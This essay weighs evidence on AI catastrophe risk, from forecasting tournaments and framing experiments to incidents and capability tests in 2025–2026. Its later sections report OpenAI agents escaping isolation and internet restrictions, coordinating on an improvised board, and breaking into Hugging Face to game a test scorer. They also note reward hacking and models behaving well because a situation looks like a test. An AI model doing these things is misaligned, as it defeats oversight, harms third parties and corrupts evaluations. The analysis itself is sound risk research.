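Experts and superforecasters did not converge in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, with the median AI expert putting the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster putting it at 0.38%.

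Superforecasters' record covers events that happen fairly often, so it is weak evidence of how well they judge very rare ones. AI as Normal Technology illustrates the problem with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. On ordinary questions, with a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

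The essay concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates, and lists reasons they may be too high. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. These reasons make a strong case against treating 3% as a measurement, but not for treating the risk as zero.

### Sceptics and the concerned

The deadlock may have arisen because participants had too little time to consider each other's arguments. The institute therefore brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, and published the results in March 2024. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly,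 so neither group's median represents experts in general.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports how far they moved. They were forecasting an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |
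| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 |

Even when concerned forecasters lowered their estimates, the sceptics had little influence on them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that six concerned forecasters lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their forecasts were also fairly close for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

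The concerned and the sceptics disagreed most about how quickly the world could change. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens, and the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. They pointed out that people cling to old tools and that new ones take years to spread, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about electricity. The concerned started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. In effect, the sceptics had put AI in the first of Freitas-Groff's classes and the concerned had put it in the third.

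The sceptics also distrusted long chains of reasoning. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 33% likely (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That is a good reason to be cautious about any detailed story of disaster. But the concerned forecasters thought survival needed many things to go right, so they could apply the same arithmetic to survival. Whether safety or disaster seems to need more things to happen depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default.

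Several sceptics who gave low estimates still found them alarmingly high given what was at stake, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

The institute also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely and the median concerned participant 25%. If testers did find it, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to about 1%. If they didn't, the median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23%. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

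### When the forecasts came due

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The other three AI questions concerned scores on standard tests of language models:

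| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, and these four failures aren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four results together. Even so, the experts did much better on every one.

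The experts had no such advantage elsewhere. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. So forecasters don't always underestimate technology. The superforecasters' assumption that things change slowly served them better on carbon capture than on AI.

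In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of a new panel. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts, who gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers another early wave, in which the median expert expected the best score on a coding benchmark to be 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

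The panel has since raised its estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question asked nine months earlier. Panelists rated the effect on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

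Experts in the same survey predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

These surveys are sensitive to wording. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, noticed that the institute had reported the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, although the question asked panelists to predict what the panel would later say. The institute corrected the report.

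### What errors about speed say about danger

A forecaster who was wrong about the olympiad might also be wrong about extinction, particularly if both forecasts relied on the belief that change is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their concern about long-term risks. This is a weak test for AI, however, because the accuracy scores combined forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and many other topics.

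The participants in the 2023 debate hadn't expected such results to settle much either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their risk estimates would change if AI solved new mathematical problems or became much better at writing code by 2030. For the typical pair of opponents, learning either answer would slightly widen the gap between their estimates. Both sides already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about whether it would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond, so an olympiad medal would be little evidence for either side.

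But faster progress also leaves less time to deal with problems, and the newest results suggest that forecasters take this seriously. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave these figures:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
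|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI remains a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that rapid progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt.

An error about the speed of AI progress therefore affects estimates of its danger. A forecaster might accept the experts' figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, consider only these two scenarios. If she thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, her estimate of catastrophe is 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If surprises persuade her that it is 60% likely, her estimate nearly doubles, to 6.8%. Changing her mind about speed could at most raise her estimate fivefold, from 2% to 10%. The sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates differed by a factor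 of about 170, so disagreement about speed to 2030 can't explain most of the gap, at least if both groups would have given the same estimates as the panel for each scenario.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, estimates that events killing at least a tenth of humanity within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 0.2% a year since 1500. At that rate, the chance of such an event between now and 2100 is about 14% (1 − 0.998⁷⁴). The panel's median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, if AI progress is rapid, was 15%. The totals are nearly the same, but the historical rate amounts to about one event in five centuries, and all of Steinhardt's catastrophes were epidemics, wars or famines. The typical expert on the panel attributed two thirds of the risk in the rapid scenario to AI, which has no record of causing catastrophes on this scale.

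The panel compared a world where AI progress happens to be slow with one where it is rapid, so the difference between 2% and 10% also doesn't measure what a deliberate slowdown would achieve. Progress might be slow because the remaining problems are hard, in which case nobody could build a dangerous system soon. If a few companies held back while others could still catch up, the risk might fall much less.

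## Surveys and experiments on historical comparisons

Forecasters who disagree about AI have compared several reference classes, but most other people hear a single story about coffee houses or leaded petrol, usually from somebody who wants to persuade them. Experiments on foreign policy suggest that such stories can change opinions modestly. No published experiment seems to have told people that earlier fears of technology proved wrong and then asked whether they wanted to slow AI, so the best available evidence comes from related subjects.

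### Munich, Vietnam and the president's reasons

Irrelevant resemblances to the past can influence people. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. The crisis was essentially the same for everyone, but he varied details that had no bearing on what to do. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials gave a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, which might remind a reader of the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler at Munich. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the Munich version were more willing to intervene.

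He found something similar among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches. They rated an invented player more highly if his description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

The experiment divided only 42 students between versions, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect. It is fair evidence that irrelevant resemblances can influence advice, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

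Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran a much bigger test, with 4,444 Americans in three experiments (*Learning From Yesterday, Today*, 2024). Participants read about a future crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030, and about the president's response. In some versions, the president also justified the response with a historical comparison, for instance that giving way to Hitler at Munich had only led to more conquests. On average, the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the comparison than without it.

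Some of that gain may come from hearing any reason at all, because the other participants had heard none. So in the third experiment, some participants read that the president was following his gut, and others read that he was following expert advice. The historical comparison did better than the gut feeling, but not detectably better than the expert advice.

Using history also raised ratings of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, nearly twice the rise in the share who expected the policy to succeed. Some of that increase is probably unsurprising, since mentioning history tends to make a speaker seem to know more about it. An executive who brings up electricity, or a campaigner who brings up asbestos, may also seem more competent and knowledgeable, whether or not the example fits.

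Two of the comparisons had no clear effect. In these, the president cited the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War to explain why he would not overthrow Iran's government, but he was proposing a limited strike. Blair and colleagues suspect that the comparisons failed because they gave people a reason to reject an alternative but no reason to support his own plan. If so, both sides in the AI debate have the same problem. The coffee story is an argument against panic but gives no reason to think that full speed is wise, and the leaded petrol story doesn't show that a pause would work.

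In these experiments, nobody argued against the president either. A voter who hears one side cite nuclear power and the other cite CFCs might keep her original view. Earlier studies of analogies in politics, which Blair and colleagues review, mostly found weak effects or none.

### Reassurance about robots

The closest thing to a test of the argument from past fears concerns jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 workers and job-seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half of those who received no information expected digital technology to raise unemployment. A randomly chosen group read that new technology both creates and destroys jobs, and that a study of several countries had found no net job losses from robots.

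Reading this reduced worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If worry follows a bell curve, the typical reader was about as worried as someone at the 44th percentile of the group that read nothing. A follow-up survey found no sign that the worry had come back.

Its effect on the policies people wanted was much less consistent. The fall in worry about unemployment came mainly from people who had been pessimistic about technology, but their views on policy didn't change. Optimists wanted less government intervention after reading the text, while people in between wanted somewhat more. On this evidence, opponents of regulation who reassure the public by citing the past may mostly strengthen the views of people who already agree with them.

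It is unclear how far this applies to fears of AI catastrophe. The text gave direct evidence about robots by reporting their measured effects on employment, whereas a list of old scares contains no measurements of AI's effects. People may also give up a worry about jobs more easily than a worry about survival.

### Warnings that mention nuclear weapons

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested alarming material instead. They had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about the dangers of AI, including a passage suggesting that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 147,000. The results were inconclusive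 for the fear that people will lose control of AI, which matters most to the case for a slowdown.

All 97 people read the nuclear comparison along with several pages of other warnings, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed. The researchers also didn't ask them about regulation or a pause.

Their main experiment, with 718 other participants, compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms, as something that "thinks", with versions that avoided such words. The wording made almost no difference. This fits poorly with Gilovich's result, in which a few suggestive details were enough to change people's advice. The two experiments tested different things, but the newer one was far larger and suggests that people respond more to a text's claims about AI than to its wording.

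Researchers could easily test the historical argument directly by randomly assigning people to read about fears that proved wrong, warnings that proved right, both, or neither, and then asking everyone whether governments should slow AI. If the effect were as large as the average effect in foreign policy experiments, about 720 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The group that read both kinds of story would be the most informative because it would be the most like the audience for the real debate.

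### Crying wolf about tornadoes

False alarms might also make people less willing to respond to later warnings, even when the false alarms aren't evidence about how common the danger is. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because forecasters issue many of them and can check each one. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings have been false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for other differences such as storm strength. They counted casualties but did not observe who took shelter, so unmeasured differences between places could explain part of the gap.

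A survey of residents in the southeastern United States gave a different result. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents had little idea of the true local ratio, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice the false alarms and act on the warnings. Self-reported behaviour is also less reliable than a count of deaths.

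If false alarms do make people careless, the effect is small or variable enough for competent researchers to disagree about whether it exists.

Forecasters have nevertheless become more reluctant to warn. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one of them said their skill had not changed but they now used a higher threshold. They therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms, though a higher threshold works only if people respond much better to the remaining warnings. Suppose 100 tornadoes each threaten one household. A forecaster who warns all 100 households, but also raises 300 false alarms elsewhere, protects 80 of them if 80% take shelter. A stricter forecaster who warns only 85 of the households needs more than 94% of them to take shelter to protect more (80 ÷ 85 ≈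 0.94).

People who warn about AI face the same choice. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and later reported no strong evidence of misuse. Huang was still bringing up the episode in 2026, but nobody has measured whether his listeners now take other warnings less seriously.

A false alarm about AI may do more harm than one about a tornado. A family that shelters unnecessarily loses part of an evening, but a country could lose years of medical progress by slowing AI when it didn't need to. People may be less willing to forgive a false alarm about AI.

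### Why experts signed the pause letter

Experts who favour restraint also draw on history. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Hardly any of the respondents had expected a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents had signed mainly to get developers, regulators and the public to pay attention.

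One anonymous signatory would have kept all the benefits of industrialisation and the internet, but wished people had done more to understand and address their side effects. Industrialisation's side effects were environmental and economic, and the internet's included harm to democracy, mental health and privacy. Struckman and Kupiec believed almost all their respondents would agree, but did not report asking them.

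Others compared AI with older branches of engineering. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, asked people to imagine a railway company that adopted the motto "move fast and break things", and said that regulation had made aviation innovative and safe. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), said that civil engineers do not build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out.

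These comparisons are more modest than a list of missed warnings. They start from the premise that railways and the internet were worth having, so Hanson's claim that blocking big changes goes badly is not an objection to them. They support building carefully, which is compatible with a slowdown but doesn't require one.

Another signatory went further and struggled to think of any point in history when a six-month cooling-off period would not have improved how people adopted a technology. A plausible counterexample is safer growth hormone, which may have been delayed after Asilomar. The harms that the first signatory listed also took decades to become clear, so six months would have revealed little about them.

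Vermeer explains this difficulty with the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet see what it will do, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. For example, the internet's designers might have made its system of addresses harder for governments to censor if they had thought of the problem early enough. An early pause therefore comes when the technology is easiest to change but people know least about what to change.

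The interviews can't show what AI experts in general think. Everyone who was asked about signing had signed, and about three quarters of those emailed did not contribute.

### What researchers take from nuclear weapons

Researchers who write about AI policy return to nuclear weapons more than to almost any other precedent. Critics object that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI is software with thousands of uses. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and replied that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. She describes three such uses:

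- **Concepts.** One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it. Rival states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the computing facilities it depends on.
- **Cautionary lessons.** In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers conclude that rivals will also reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.
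- **Imagination.** Because governments once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, people can propose something equally ambitious for AI without seeming absurd.

Hatz is right about concepts, since a theory of deterrence can help people think about AI even where it doesn't apply. But cautionary lessons require the two cases to be more similar than she allows. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to coordinate before they approach China. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning to him only if China would object for reasons like the Soviet Union's, and China's dismissal of pacing as a Cold War tactic suggests that it might. A precedent can also make a bold plan respectable, but that doesn't make the plan more likely to work.

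Hatz also reports the researchers' doubts, chiefly that nuclear history is a single case and that nobody can know how it would have gone otherwise. Her review included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, so it can't show how often researchers looked at the same history and found nothing they could use.

Vermeer compared AI with four technologies, which he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments or scientists had handled them. He concluded that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like:

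| If AI turns out to be | The most useful precedent |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology, with an international regime |
| Low in risk | The internet, with private bodies setting most of the rules |
| Very dangerous but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering, with norms that scientists agree among themselves |

The fourth technology, encryption, serves mostly as a warning. American export controls damaged trust and weakened security, and determined users got strong encryption anyway.

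This advice is sensible for designing rules, but it helps less in deciding whether to slow down, because governments may have to decide before they know which row of the table applies.

Even the nuclear record can be read in opposite ways. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. He sees this as a success for efforts to stop their spread. A sceptic could instead count Kennedy's prediction as a false alarm.

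### What polls can measure

The polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think AI is moving too fast, while 8% think it is moving too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

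People outside the United States are also concerned about AI safety. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and randomly varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

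Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment measured how the features of a policy affect its popularity, and none of the features was a pause or a historical argument. It found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, while whether they leaned left or right made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have shifted opinion. A serious AI accident might therefore shift public opinion more than any historical argument.

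The polls show how worried people are, but not how any argument has changed that worry. The 64% figure might have been 75% without the coffee story, so it doesn't show that the story persuaded no one. Comparing people who know the story with people who don't would not isolate its effect either, since those who already dislike regulation are probably more likely to hear it and pass it on. Random assignment is needed to separate the effect of an argument from the kind of person who encounters it.

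Polls that find majority support for slower AI progress also don't measure how much people would give up to get it. A respondent can say that AI is developing too fast without considering that a slowdown could delay a cancer drug or give China a lead, and a government that imposed a slowdown would have to defend those consequences.

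## Evidence from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of a slowdown often say that AI differs from coffee and railways because its dangers have begun to appear in tests and accidents. Opponents reply that people in the field have been issuing warnings for years and nothing terrible has happened. Both sides may be right about the facts, because a finding can be alarming without being good evidence of danger.

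A finding supports a warning only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. For AI, the danger is real if continuing at the present pace carries a serious risk of irreversible catastrophe, and the warning is a false alarm if ordinary security, monitoring and lawsuits would keep the harm manageable. Nobody has measured how likely any finding is in either case, so the figures people give are rough judgements, but writing them down helps people consider both cases.

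### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared the full model would be used to produce fake news and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. But headlines called the model "too dangerous to release", and critics still remember it that way. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) lists the episode among overblown predictions by Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time.

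OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then two recent graduates had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding GPT-2 back prevented little harm, partly because the model could do little harm and partly because others could build the same thing. People also missed little during the nine-month delay, because the model's text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs.

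The fear was wrong about GPT-2 but more accurate about text generators in general. In 2024 OpenAI reported that propagandists linked to several countries had used its later models to write posts and comments, though it saw no sign that this had won them a bigger audience.

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter also came too early, because the models of that time couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, favour adjustable limits on how fast a risky technology grows, but with hindsight they also call the letter premature. They argue that the more powerful systems built since then had caused no significant harm, and that building them had taught people a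 great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

A warning can be right about the harm but wrong about the timing. If a surveyor says that a clifftop house will fall into the sea within five years and it falls after fifteen, the owners were still unwise to ignore him. But someone who predicts a stock market crash every year can also claim to have been merely early. To deserve credit, a forecaster should have said how the harm would come about, and later events should fit that description.

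The 2023 letter partly meets this standard. It described laboratories racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, and OpenAI's agents were a fair example three years later. The letter also asked for shared safety rules audited by independent experts, whose role would be much like that of the embedded evaluators Amodei now wants. People could have started hiring and training such auditors in 2023, however primitive the models were, so there was useful work to do during a pause. This supports the letter's other requests more than the pause itself.

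A person's past warnings also affect how much a new one should count. Someone who calls for a halt every year provides little information by doing it again. Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 is somewhat more informative because he did not sign the 2023 letter, which showed that he does not make such calls automatically.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hard hacking problems. The company intended the agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

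OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within hours, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack had no effect on their scores.

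Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Sharp calls the fallout "exceptionally limited", and Amodei agrees that the economic damage was minimal.

OpenAI's slow response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face is more worrying than the damage. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, about a week after the worst of the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on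 Hugging Face*).

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns:

- They looked for credit in ways that the test's designers had not intended, a problem known as reward hacking.
- They kept going on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

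Reward hacking is an old problem. OpenAI mentions a game-playing program that kept collecting the same points in a boat race instead of finishing the course. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

METR and Redwood looked almost entirely at the week of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and planned repairs, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those subjects. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. This omission is serious because an instruction to succeed at any cost would make the episode less surprising.

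Such an incident is still fairly easy to explain if the larger fear is a false alarm. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, reduced their safeguards, and given them a lot of computing power and some tasks that may have been impossible. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is roughly what one would expect if ordinary precautions work.

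If the danger is real, however, the incident is close to what people had warned about. Hundreds of agents pursued a goal that nobody had set, and some continued after writing that they were probably not authorised to. The hundredfold drop is only limited reassurance, because those who fear losing control of AI worry most about powerful models inside a laboratory, where OpenAI had left those protections off. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

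A reasonable guess is that an incident this serious was 80% likely by mid-2026 if the danger is real and 30% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7, which should make a fair-minded sceptic more worried but is far from proof.

The limited damage so far is weak evidence against the warnings. The main warnings concern systems more capable than those of July 2026, so limited damage was likely whether or not the warnings are correct. If it was 95% likely given a false alarm and 85% likely given a real danger, observing it multiplies the odds of a real danger by about 0.9.

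Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do much more harm. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sharp complains that AI leaders' fears are vague and can't be disproved. Amodei's prediction does have a date, but it is only about what a swarm could do, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 wouldn't disprove it. Measurements of hacking ability are a better test.

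### Hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

The institute then built harder networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, never broke into it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess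 their defences at once.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security staff were watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

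Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate set of tests, in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, but neither solved any of the hardest problems:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Progress has also been faster than the testers expected. The institute tracks the longest hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow to 2.8 times its starting value at the older rate (2^(12/8)) and nearly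 6 times at the newer one (2^(12/4.7)).

These results are a nearly direct measure of the risk that criminals or hostile states will misuse AI. OpenAI expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar ability soon. The damage will depend largely on whether defenders can use that ability first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of a programme to secure it, and that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a similar effort at OpenAI.

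The tests are weaker evidence for the fear that people will lose control of AI. They show that a disobedient model could do more harm, but not that models will disobey. Many people who think AI will stay under control also expect it to become extremely capable, as the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting debate did. If gains this large were 90% likely given a real danger and 60% likely given a false alarm, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. The test results also overlap with the evidence from July, since the agents could attack Hugging Face only because they had become good at hacking.

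### Whether newer models behave better

In OpenAI's own tests, its Astra model was far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions, SecurityWeek reports. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59%.

In September 2026, however, the AI Security Institute announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a model can improve on the behaviour its developer tests and still do badly when an outsider tests something else.

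The July incident is another reason for caution. OpenAI found that the agents often reasoned about how the test would score them. A model that does this may behave well in a safety test partly because the situation looks like a test.

The developer's better results were perhaps 70% likely if ordinary methods are enough to control AI and 50% likely if they are not. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of about 0.7, which would offset part of the evidence from the Hugging Face attack. The results would offset more of it if outside testers had found the same improvement.

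### AI's share of AI research

AI systems are doing more of the work that recursive self-improvement depends on. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their own output about fourfold, which the company suspects is also too high.

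Fixed tasks give better evidence than employees' estimates. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the program run about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer model made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

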